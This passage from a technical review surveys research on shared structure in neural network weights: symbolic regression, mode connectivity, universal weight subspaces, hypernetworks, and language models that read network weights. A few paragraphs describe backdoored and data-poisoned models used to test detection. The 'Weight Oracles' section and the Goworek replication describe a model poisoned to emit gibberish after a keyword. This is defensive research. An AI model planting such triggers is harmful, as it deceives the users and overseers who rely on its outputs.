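Real data have the same problem. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues, 2025) compared four programs that fit one formula to several datasets. One test used 26 rotation curves, which show how fast matter orbits at different distances X from the centre of a galaxy. All four programs fitted the curves well, but with very different formulas. PySR's was A + √(X^(KX) + B), where K is the same for every curve and A and B vary. Operon's was essentially A·(B + C·e^(DX))^E,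 where all five constants vary.

On another problem, the conversion of sugar by an enzyme, three of the four programs fitted the data closely. The fraction of sugar converted has to stay between 0 and 1, so only one of the formulas was clearly plausible. Russeil and colleagues ran each program with ten seeds per setting but printed only its best formula for each problem, so the paper doesn't show how often a program's runs produce the same formula.

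These programs work on data and do not need a trained neural network. They could directly test whether several networks share a functional form by treating each network's inputs and outputs as a separate dataset. None of these three papers reports such a test.

### Shared features and separate constants

A network can also be built to separate a shared form from constants that vary. *Interpretable Meta-Learning of Physical Systems* (Blanke and Lelarge, 2023) proposes a network called CAMEL that learns from several experiments at once. All the experiments share the part of the network that turns the input x into a list of features, v(x), but each experiment has its own short list of weights, w. In the simplest version, the network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a prediction.

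For the three springs, one feature is enough. The network might learn v(x) = −x with weights of 2, 3 and 5, while another training run might learn v(x) = −x/2 with weights of 4, 6 and 10. This is the same weight symmetry as in the two-weight network. But someone who knows that the first spring has a stiffness of 2 can tell that the second run's weights are twice the true values, and can halve the other two weights to find the stiffness of the other springs.

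Blanke and Lelarge prove a general version of this result for systems whose output is a weighted sum of the unknown physical constants. A linear transformation converts the learned weights into the true constants if the network fits the training data perfectly, the experiments all use the same inputs, and the constants and inputs vary enough. Researchers can estimate this transformation from experiments whose constants they already know.

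One test of whether a single law holds across related datasets used the electric potential around three charges. Their positions were fixed, but their values changed from one experiment to the next. After training on ten experiments, the method identified the charges in new ones with an error of less than 1%. In a version with four charges, it also predicted the potential when two were negative, although it had trained only on positive ones.

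CAMEL relies on the output being linear in the constants. When Blanke and Lelarge tilted and shifted one plate of a simulated capacitor, CAMEL identified small changes well, because almost any smooth dependence is nearly linear over a short range. For large changes, it was no more accurate than some other methods. CAMEL also recovers only the constants, while the features remain a neural network, so finding the law would still require symbolic distillation.

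### What related networks share without being told to

CAMEL makes part of the network the same for every experiment. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, looked for shared parts in separately trained networks. Each network had four hidden layers and learned the electric potential inside a square with grounded edges. The problems differed in the position of a charge inside the square, and for each position they trained four networks with different seeds.

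Another group had tried to compare such networks through their weights, with inconclusive results, so Magill and colleagues compared the activity of the layers instead. They used SVCCA, which finds the weighted sums of one layer's activity that correlate best with weighted sums of another's. The sum of these correlations is roughly the number of dimensions the two layers share.

The first layers of wide networks shared about nine dimensions, regardless of the seed and the position of the charge. Two of these gave a point's horizontal and vertical position, in rotated form. The others combined to pick out the corners, sides and centre of the square. Later layers were increasingly specific to one problem, although the third layer became more general in networks of medium width.

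To check this, the researchers took layers from a network trained with the charge in one position, froze them, and trained the remaining layers for another position. They compared the error with that of a network whose frozen layers had been trained for that same position. Reusing the first one or two layers multiplied the error by about five, which was within the normal variation between runs. Reusing all four multiplied it by about 100,000.

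The first layers shared a set of coordinates suited to a square, not the law that these problems have in common. That law is Poisson's equation, which relates the potential to the charge. All the networks had to satisfy it because the researchers had written it into the training procedure. The shared coordinates had no unique form, since repeated analyses of the same networks gave slightly different combinations of the nine dimensions.

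## Regularities in the weights of many trained networks

Magill and colleagues compared the activity of their networks, but finding a formula for the weights requires comparing the weights themselves. The two-weight network has such a formula. If both weights start slightly above zero, training on y = kx brings each to about √k, so anyone who knows k can calculate the weights without training the network. In larger networks, researchers look for weaker regularities, such as directions, filters or statistics that recur across networks.

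### Matching the units of two networks

Networks that have learned the same features usually store them in a different order, so researchers have to match their units before comparing their weights. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reorder the units of one network to resemble those of another, which doesn't change the function the reordered network computes. They can't try every order, because a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them.

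"Git Re-Basin" proposes three ways to reorder one network's units so that they line up with another's. Activation matching runs both networks on the same examples and pairs units that respond similarly. Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no examples. The third method, which is the slowest, learns the order by training and aims to make a network with the average of the two networks' weights perform as well as possible.

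The network that computes |x| with two ReLU units illustrates weight matching. Network A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Network B has incoming weights (−0.9, 1.1) and outgoing weights (1.1, 0.9), so it computes 0.99|x|.

1. Score every pair of units by multiplying their incoming weights, multiplying their outgoing weights, and adding the two products. A's first unit scores −0.9 + 1.1 = 0.2 with B's first unit and 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 with B's second. A's second unit scores 2.0 and −0.2.
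2. Choose the pairing with the highest total. Keeping B's order gives 0, and swapping its units gives 4.0.
3. Swap B's units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.
4. If there are several hidden layers, repeat this for each layer in random order until nothing changes, because reordering one layer alters the scores in its neighbours.

Averaging the matched networks gives a network that computes 0.9975|x|. Without the swap, the average would compute 0.1x for positive x and zero for negative x. In networks with several layers, finding the best order within every layer at once is NP-hard, so step 4 may return a worse order, but it takes only seconds to a few minutes.

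### The loss between two networks

To test a match, researchers move in a straight line from A's weights to B's and measure the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. A network a fraction λ of the way along has the weights (1 − λ)A + λB. The result is a single number:

barrier = highest loss on the line − average loss of the two ends

In the example, the squared error on the test inputs x = 1 and x = −1 halfway between the two networks is about 0.9 without the swap and less than 0.00001 with it. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero.

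All three methods brought the barrier to zero for networks that recognise handwritten digits. When ResNets, a common type of image network, were trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the barrier left after weight matching shrank as the networks got wider and disappeared in the widest. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

These results support a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks found by ordinary training would lie in a single low-loss region if their units were reordered appropriately. Training from different seeds would then produce variations on one solution, and the networks would have much more in common than just their outputs.

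The conjecture has limits. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect narrow networks or networks early in training. They also constructed networks with low loss that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training would not produce them. Connectivity therefore depends on which solutions training reaches, as well as on the network's design. A failed match is also hard to interpret, because nobody can check every other order.

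Matching also partly works for networks trained on different but related datasets. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, into two parts and trained a network on each. One part had 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second part had the rest. The average of the two matched networks had a lower loss on the full test set than either network, but it was not more accurate, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data.

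To merge more than two networks, *Git Re-Basin* matches each network in turn to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an average of unmatched networks may perform poorly, which would make it a bad target for matching. Its method instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so eight networks take three stages.

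### Matching transformers

Comparing the weights of transformers requires accounting for other symmetries besides the order of units. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Rotating the list doesn't change the output if all the layers' weights rotate with it. Within an attention head, only certain products of weight tables affect the output.

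Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for these symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They matched heads by comparing the products, found the best rotation for the running list, and then trained the match to reduce the loss along the line between the networks. They found the first low-barrier and zero-barrier lines between independently trained vision transformers, which process images, and between GPT-2 language models.

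Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach to larger models. They measured these barriers for one vision transformer and three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models:

| Method | Vision transformer (large) | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
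| No matching | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Theus and colleagues' learned matching | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen's learned matching | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

For language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A barrier of 6.28 means that this probability typically falls by a factor of more than 500 along the line, compared with a factor of 1.2 for a barrier of 0.18.

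Weight matching hardly helped, and it raised two of the Pythia barriers. The similarity between these transformers only appears when the matching uses data. That makes the result slightly weaker evidence of a shared solution, because learned matching can adjust so many numbers, including 294,528 angles for a single rotation of a list of 768 numbers. These adjustments can't change what either network computes, but they are trained specifically to make the networks in between work. Running the same procedure on two networks with nothing in common would show how much of the improvement comes from this flexibility.

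Li and Shen transform both networks instead of only one. They prove that this adds no new possibilities, because both transformations could be combined and applied to one network, yet it reduced the barrier for the smallest Pythia model in the table from 0.27 to 0.18. The improvement must come from an easier search, so a barrier that remains after matching doesn't prove that two networks have learned different things. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the remaining barriers.

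### The universal subspace

Matching shows that two networks are alike without describing what they share. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that, in each layer, the weights of networks with the same architecture vary mostly along a few shared directions, largely regardless of the networks' tasks, data or starting weights.

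In a small example of the method, the two-weight network is trained separately on y = 4x, y = 6.25x and y = 9x, with both weights starting slightly above zero. The weights end near (2, 2), (2.5, 2.5) and (3, 3), respectively.

1. Calculate the average of the weights, (2.5, 2.5), and subtract it from each network. This leaves (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).
2. Find the direction in which the networks differ most. Here it is (1, 1), and it accounts for all the variance.
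3. Keep as many directions as it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance, and discard the rest.
4. Describe each network by its position along the remaining directions. Here that takes one number per network: −0.5, 0 or 0.5.
5. To rebuild a network, multiply the directions by its numbers and add the average back.

In real networks, the method treats each layer separately and looks for directions among the columns of its weight table, the rows, or both. A 768-by-768 table has 589,824 weights. With 16 directions for the columns, each network needs 12,288 numbers for this table. Adding 16 directions for the rows reduces that to 256.

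Kaushik and colleagues downloaded about 500 vision transformers trained on medical, satellite, synthetic and other images. Leaving out the first and last layers, they found that a few directions captured most of the variance in the weights. They found the same pattern in 50 versions of the language model LLaMA3-8B and 177 versions of GPT-2. They also analysed 500 sets of corrections to the language model Mistral-7B, each trained for a different task, and found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions per layer.

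Variance is not the same as performance, since a small change in the weights can matter a great deal. The researchers therefore rebuilt networks from the shared directions and tested them:

| Networks | Original accuracy | Accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers from the collection | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Five vision transformers from outside it | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50s, some fine-tuned and some trained from scratch | 90.9% | 87.6% |
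| ResNet-50s trained from scratch, on new tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

The vision transformers from outside the collection are the better test, because their weights weren't used to choose the directions. Their error rate rose by 40%, from 8.7% to 12.2%. That is a substantial loss, but small given how much of each network the method discards. Rebuilding the Mistral corrections from the discarded directions gave far worse performance than rebuilding them from the kept ones.

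### Models with a common ancestor

The most serious objection is that fine-tuning usually changes a network's weights only slightly, so models fine-tuned from the same base model will resemble each other whatever they have learned since. All 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, and all 500 sets of corrections apply to the same Mistral model. Critics believe that the vision transformers share a base model too. Kaushik and colleagues describe the models' starting weights as varied, but they took the models from a public website without filtering them.

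An ancestor can easily influence the method's result. If the method averages each weight over all the models, the average will be close to the ancestor's weights. A rebuilt model then starts out as a working network, and the shared directions only have to describe what fine-tuning changed. If the method instead averages over a table's columns as well as over the models, most of the ancestor's weights stay in the data, and 500 near-copies of the same table will share their main directions.

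Networks fine-tuned from the same network also don't need their units matched. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that researchers usually find low-loss straight lines between networks either after matching the networks' units or when the networks shared the early part of their training. Fine-tuned copies shared that early training, so their units are already in the same order.

Even the direction in which fine-tuning changes a model's weights may reflect the training method. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset with six loss functions. Three of these changed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Another, DPO, changed them in an unrelated direction and produced the most accurate model, which solved 93.5% of a set of school mathematics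 problems, compared with 87–88% for the others. Since the data were the same each time, the data alone can't have determined the direction. A large collection of public models might therefore share directions partly because most people use similar training methods.

Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine ResNet-50s, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, and the rebuilt networks kept most of their accuracy on new tasks. They also analysed 20 networks, again trained from scratch, that each generate a single three-dimensional shape, and rebuilding them preserved the shapes. A common ancestor can't explain these results, but both collections are small and scored low on the researchers' own measure of reliability.

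Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the directions estimated from a sample of tasks approach the true shared directions as the sample grows. One part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves it. But the theorem doesn't show that a few directions are enough, and they call it motivation for their method rather than a proof that the subspace is universal.

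### Compression without a rule

Even if the subspace is real and has nothing to do with ancestry, it would be a way to compress networks, not a rule about the domain. In the two-weight example, the direction (1, 1) captures everything the three networks have in common. It arises because both weights started near zero, and it would be the same for any positive k. The data determine the position along the line, but interpreting that position requires knowing that the network multiplies its two weights.

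Similarly, if the vision transformers for medical scans and satellite photographs share their directions, those directions can't contain the information that distinguishes a scan from a photograph. That information must be in each network's own numbers or in the layers that the analysis left out.

Compression is still useful because storing the shared directions once, with a short list of numbers for each model, takes less than a hundredth of the memory needed to store the models separately. Learning new tasks also takes less training. Kaushik and colleagues froze the directions in a vision transformer and trained about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million weights. The model was 96.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for full training. The gap was wider on a set of flower photographs (90.1% versus 98.8%), so the shared directions evidently leave out some of what a network needs to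 tell flowers apart.

### Filters that recur in image networks

Image networks have a regularity that people can see. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each layer turns its input into many processed versions of the image, called channels, and each filter connects one input channel to one output channel.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained a convolutional network with 7-by-7 filters on ImageNet. For each layer, they calculated how the weights at the 49 positions in a filter vary together, averaged over all channels, and extracted the patterns that account for most of the variation. From the second layer on, the leading patterns were nearly the same in every layer, though they grew slightly wider with depth. The layers differed mainly in how strongly each pattern featured.

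Similar patterns appeared with filters of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 weights, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They even appeared, slightly distorted, when the researchers gave the ImageNet pictures random labels. The patterns must therefore come from the pictures themselves, the network's design or the training procedure, rather than from learning what the pictures show. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three.

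Trockman and colleagues, whom Guth and Ménard cite, found a regularity that comes closer to a formula. A mathematical model can describe how the weights in learned filters vary together, so someone could write down suitable filters without training them. Guth and Ménard similarly fixed the patterns they had found as filters and trained only the weights that mix the channels. The network kept most of its performance.

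But the filters may not hold much of what a network learns. Guth and Ménard also cite Cazenavette and colleagues, who left the filters at their random starting values, trained only the weights that mix channels, and reached similar performance. Training does produce the recurring patterns, but a network can apparently perform about as well without them. Most of the learning takes place in the mixing weights, which are harder to compare.

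### The same statistics from different weights

Comparing the mixing weights again requires matching the two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues pair individual units, but Guth and Ménard use a rotation. They run both networks on the same images and find the rotation that brings a layer's activity in one network as close as possible to the same layer's activity in the other. They then apply that rotation to the next layer's weights, so that a unit in one network can be compared with units in the other.

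They ask whether the two populations of units have the same covariance, a table that records how strongly each pair of incoming weights varies together. The individual units don't have to match, just as two towns can have the same spread of heights and body weights, and the same relationship between height and body weight, without sharing any residents.

The covariance of a trained layer's weights is the sum of a part that training produced and a part left over from the random starting weights. To remove the leftover part, Guth and Ménard discard any direction in which the weights vary no more than they could by chance. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, the cut-off is four times the variance of the starting weights. They found that the learned parts were similar across datasets of natural images well beyond the first few layers, although less similar than the filters were. In a comparison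 of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the matching directions accounted for almost all of the performance.

These methods come from the "rainbow" model of Guth and colleagues (2023), which describes a trained network by the covariance of each layer's weights instead of by the individual weights. The strongest support for the model is that one can sometimes draw new units at random with the same covariance in each layer, adjust them to the previous layer, and get a network that performs about as well as the original. In those cases, training has learned the distribution of the weights, and their individual values are largely due to chance.

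The rainbow model is therefore a statistical formula for weights, but a long one. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and its covariance has 131,328 separate entries. The description can be much shorter because the learned part lies in relatively few directions, but it is still a table of numbers without a stated meaning, and it comes from a trained network. A formula for the covariances in terms of the images would be a much bigger step towards a rule about the domain.

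### Networks that generate weights

Another way to look for a formula is to train a network, called a hypernetwork, whose outputs are the weights of another network. If the hypernetwork produces good weights for problems outside its training data, it must have learned some regularity that connects problems to weights.

*MotherNet* takes a new training set of tabular data and produces the weights of a classifier in a single pass, without training the classifier. The link between data and weights is evidently regular enough to learn, at least for these problems. But MotherNet is itself a large trained network, so its description of that link is too long to count as a general formula.

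Modular addition is a better place to look for something shorter, because the problem depends on one number, the modulus. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues built a hypernetwork that takes a prime p and outputs a network for adding modulo p. During training, they tested each generated network on sums and used its errors to adjust the hypernetwork, so they didn't need a collection of trained networks to copy. The generated networks were almost perfect for primes used in training. For new primes, the researchers claim only "nontrivial generalization", which is well short of a rule that works for every p.

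The same four researchers improved on this in *Structure-Aware Graph Hypernetworks for Neural Program Synthesis* (2026). Earlier hypernetworks produced weights as one long list and treated two networks that differed only in the order of their units as different answers. The new hypernetwork uses a graph of the network's connections, so it can treat equivalent networks alike. It generalised substantially better to new cases on modular addition, list tasks and simple visual puzzles.

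The researchers found the circular clock arrangement in the generated transformers, and a compact closed-form expression that gives the weights as a function of p. The clock arrangement shows how such an expression is possible, since p determines every number's angle once the frequency is fixed. With a frequency of 1, changing p from 59 to 61 moves the number 10 from 61.0° to 59.0°, and the same expression gives every other position for every p.

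This expression is the closest of these results to a formula for weights that also reflects the domain, since it contains p and the circular structure of the problem. However, it describes only networks generated by one hypernetwork. The frequencies in separately trained networks are almost arbitrary, as in the four seeds that Chughtai and colleagues trained for p = 113. Training a single hypernetwork for many primes favors using the same solution each time, which probably helps make the generated weights so regular. The expression may therefore give one good way to set the weights without predicting the weights that ordinary training would find.

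A generator can also find more than one solution to a problem. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) designed a hypernetwork that can limit the complexity of the networks it generates, and used it to look for algorithms that people had not thought of. For the task of adding up the absolute values of a list of numbers, they found three algorithms, only one of which they had expected. The hypernetwork could also generate correct networks for list lengths it was not trained on. Weights can therefore follow a general pattern within each algorithm even when several algorithms solve the same task.

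## Models that read weights and write down the rule

Other researchers have built models that take in a network's weights and output a formula, a program or a description in words, which is the reverse of what a hypernetwork does. Such a model could perform rule extraction or symbolic regression in one step, without a new search for each network.

### Networks trained as readers

In 2020 Christian Bartelt, Sascha Marton and Heiner Stuckenschmidt introduced one such system, xRAI. At its centre is an interpretation net, a network that they trained entirely on synthetic examples:

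1. Generate many random functions of one type, either low-order polynomials or Boolean formulae.
2. Train a small network on data from each function.
3. Pair each trained network's weights with the function behind its data, written as a list of numbers. For a polynomial, these are the coefficients.
4. Train the interpretation net to predict the function from the weights.

With the two-weight network, the training pairs would include (2, 3) → 6, (1, 6) → 6 and (2, 3.5) → 7, and the interpretation net would have to learn to multiply the two weights. Larger networks are harder to read because weight symmetries let many different sets of weights produce the same function. Marton and colleagues later extended interpretation nets to decision trees.

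The target in step 3 is the function the network was supposed to learn, which may differ from the one it learned. The output is therefore partly a guess about the domain, based on the functions in the training set. An interpretation net trained on polynomials also returns a polynomial for every network, even one that has learned a sine wave.

*nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the coefficients of a polynomial directly from a network's weights, without a trained reader. It replaces each unit's nonlinear function with a polynomial that is close to it near zero, such as z − z³/3 for tanh z. At z = 0.5 this polynomial gives 0.458, and the true value is 0.462. At z = 2 it gives −0.667 instead of 0.964, so the method needs limits on the size of the weights during training, which the nn2poly package supplies.

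An even simpler method works for some Boolean formulae. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks on random formulae that join their inputs in pairs, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". For each input, the researchers listed the absolute values of its first-layer weights, then paired the inputs whose lists correlated most closely. This recovered the formulae almost perfectly whenever the network had enough training data to answer new cases correctly. Ordinary training can thus leave a formula that can be read from the weights, at least by someone who already knows its general form.

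*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) tested how well a trained reader works on networks unlike its training examples. The study used 60,000 image networks that shared about two-thirds of their weights. Atkinson retrained the remaining weights in each network to pick out one of 1,000 kinds of picture, and trained a reader with 400 million weights to identify the kind. At first, the right answer was among the reader's top ten guesses 47% of the time. Adding up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training set raised this to 86.2%, and the reader's first guess was then right 71.3% of the time.

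The reader did much worse on networks trained to pick out two kinds of picture: both kinds were among its top ten guesses only 8.1% of the time. Atkinson also scrambled the units of some networks without moving their other weights to match, which ruins what a network computes but preserves each layer's overall statistics. The reader's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so it must have relied partly on those statistics and not only on what the network computed.

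In a smaller experiment, a weight-reading model had to distinguish recurrent networks that had learned to accept any string of a's from those that had learned to accept only strings with an even number of a's. It needed more than 100,000 example networks to do this well. Running each network on the string "a" would have been far easier, because a correct network accepts it under the first rule and rejects it under the second.

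### Decompiling transformers built from programs

Models that read weights need many example networks whose rules are known, and the RASP compiler Tracr can supply them. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* trained a decompiler on many programs paired with their compiled weights. The decompiler reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals.

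This success may not carry over to ordinary transformers. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the network's activity, and its attention heads select positions by strict yes-or-no conditions. Training need not produce either feature. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes an extra step that translates compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. A decompiler trained only on the original compiled transformers would probably fail on the translated ones. The procedure that Huang and colleagues used on small trained transformers does not depend on such examples, and it checks each program against the network.

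### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000. They constantly generated new transformers so that the language model could not memorise them. Each transformer had learned a random assignment of 1,000 tokens to ten classes, so there was no short formula to find. The first goal was only to predict a transformer's output from its weights.

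The basic operation is a weighted sum. For about 2,000 training steps, the language model was no better than chance at identifying the largest of ten such sums, then its accuracy jumped to about 92%. But it could not learn to carry out a whole block of hidden units, and its accuracy stayed at 45%. The block adds its result to its own input. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier using only that input, and none of the block's weights, would score 45.1%, so the model had apparently learned this shortcut. They then used ordinary code for everything except five sets of weighted sums, and accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

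The researchers acknowledge that code could also have done the weighted sums. In the experiment, a language model learned to use weights as numbers, but it reproduced a network's outputs without describing them.

For the second goal, they trained the model to answer 17 questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons, by choosing from a fixed set of short answers. The training examples included networks with deliberate faults, but none with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a particular output. The model still rated a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 93% of the time for the simplest type of backdoor and 81% of the time across four types.

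The second figure fell to 73% when Kabra and colleagues started from the version that had learned to simulate networks, so being able to work out a network's outputs did not generally help in diagnosing it. They say their model detects statistical traces of a backdoor, not its mechanism. The model is useful for sorting networks, but it does not write down the rule any of them follows.

### General language models

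These models all needed special training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can read weights printed as text. Given the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also wrote the weights of working networks from scratch and repaired a small language model by changing 0.016% of its weights.

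Some critics thought that the report made the reading sound more impressive than it was. *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) pointed out that Astra read raw numbers only for small networks and used Python for the language models. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that the game networks contained many clues about the games. Their inputs were the cells of a grid, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code turned the first-layer weights into a map on which Breakout's paddle appeared as a line along the bottom.

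In another experiment in *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reports that Astra correctly named the shapes that three image-generating networks draw but depicted them as outlines, when the networks draw filled shapes. A model can therefore name what a network draws and still describe the network's function incorrectly.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test within days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They showed four networks three times each to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each table, both models did no better than chance, so the correct answers depended on the weights.

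Smaller models are less reliable. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran an open model once on each of three of the four games, and it identified all three. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each of the four games, and it was right in 50 of 132 attempts.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, removed the helpful grid by using networks that played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have known from published lists which byte stores which object's position.

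Claude did worse when asked what data a network had learned from. Kundu showed it the middle layers of three language models, one trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts. In the same attempts it always found the attention head that copies earlier text, which can be calculated from the weights.

Kundu's replication also shows that quite different changes to the weights can have a similar effect. The small language model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra had removed a pattern from two of the model's middle layers, which raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude changed how the model turns its final activity into words, and the score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%.

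### Written networks and trained networks

Goworek and colleagues also had Astra write a network to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. They then gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code, but their instructions forbade running the network.

The two programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also show the same mechanism. Two units detect the ball's direction, four others compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there. No part of the network responds to the bricks. Programs extracted from three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1 compared with the first network's 503, matched those networks equally well, including their mistakes.

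These formulae are short and faithful, but the networks started out as programs. Astra worked out a strategy and translated it into weights, much as Tracr does. The nonzero weights Astra wrote had a median size of 10, and many units acted as on/off switches. In a network trained on the game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and their median size is 0.08.

On trained networks, the models mostly read the input layer. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times:

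- **Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. It did not realise that the player hits a mole by standing still, and thought that stepping on the mole was enough. When an earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, Astra found exactly those six.
- **An asteroid that tries to hit a spaceship.** Astra correctly described an agent moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it missed that the ship fires the hazards. It called the game Frogger all three times.
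- **A shooting game.** The player stays on one row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out in one attempt and took the targets for things to catch in the other two.

Astra evidently read the networks, since it found the six holes. But it mainly learned where things are on the board, which a map like Goedecke's also shows. The rule for playing the game depends on what later layers do with that information.

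Tests on small language models gave a similar result. Goworek and colleagues trained one model on text that made it write gibberish after a certain keyword, and another on clean text. Astra picked out the poisoned model from the weights in all 10 attempts, but it never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) found the same divide in a much larger test. Astra could write and run analysis programs and could run a network at most 50 times, but it could not train anything. It passed all 478 cases in which a program had constructed the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights.

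One of the constructed networks had six counters that each returned to their starting value after a fixed number of steps. Astra had to calculate how long each of the network's outputs would take to repeat, which could be more than 10¹³ steps, but a single permitted run covered only 1,024. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and combined the lengths using the Chinese remainder theorem, which also came up with modular addition. For example, two counters with cycles of 7 and 13 steps are both back at their starting values after 91 steps. Astra solved all 20 cases without running the network, so access to the weights can be decisive when the behaviour takes too long to observe.

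The failures are weaker evidence that trained weights are unreadable, because 228 of them also depended on how the network would treat real data that Astra did not have. Performance is also improving quickly. Astra passed 13 of 30 cases chosen from tasks where it had done badly, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29.

### Remembered datasets

A language model that has read about thousands of standard datasets can often guess what a network does from very little evidence. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, designed a test to distinguish such guessing from reading the weights. Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, received the roughly 125,000 weights of each of several image networks. When the networks had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it identified the dataset from their weights with at least 90% confidence.

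CIFAR-10's ten classes have a standard order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Ahmed rearranged the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changed only the numbering, and the network was as accurate as before. Claude correctly saw that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, so it had read the last layer. But it named the classes by their standard positions, and labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

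Claude took the grouping from the weights and the names from memory. It had made this distinction itself for a network with the usual order, explaining that the weights showed which outputs formed pairs but not which member of a pair was which.

Unfamiliar data caused similar mistakes. Claude mistook networks trained on Japanese characters for digit classifiers, and three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Another network sorted satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude found a real link between a green feature and one of this network's outputs, but labelled the output "frog" when it represented trees.

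Some of its calculations were precise. It worked out that one network had stopped after three training steps, because stored values that shrink by a factor of 0.9 at each step had reached about 0.73, or 0.9³. Ahmed ran most tests only once, including the one with the rearranged outputs, and nobody could trace 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. The results still show that correctly naming a famous dataset is poor evidence that a model has understood the network.

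### Planted relationships in patient data

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, avoided famous datasets by inventing their own. They simulated cohorts of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain, each with ten clinical characteristics and ten made-up laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, between 0 and 10. A formula gave each patient's log-odds of dying within a month, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The laboratory values had no effect, except that some versions of the formula included one planted relationship:

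- **A threshold:** 0.9·max(l₃ − 6, 0). Risk is unaffected by l₃ up to 6 and then rises. A value of 8 adds 1.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by about six.
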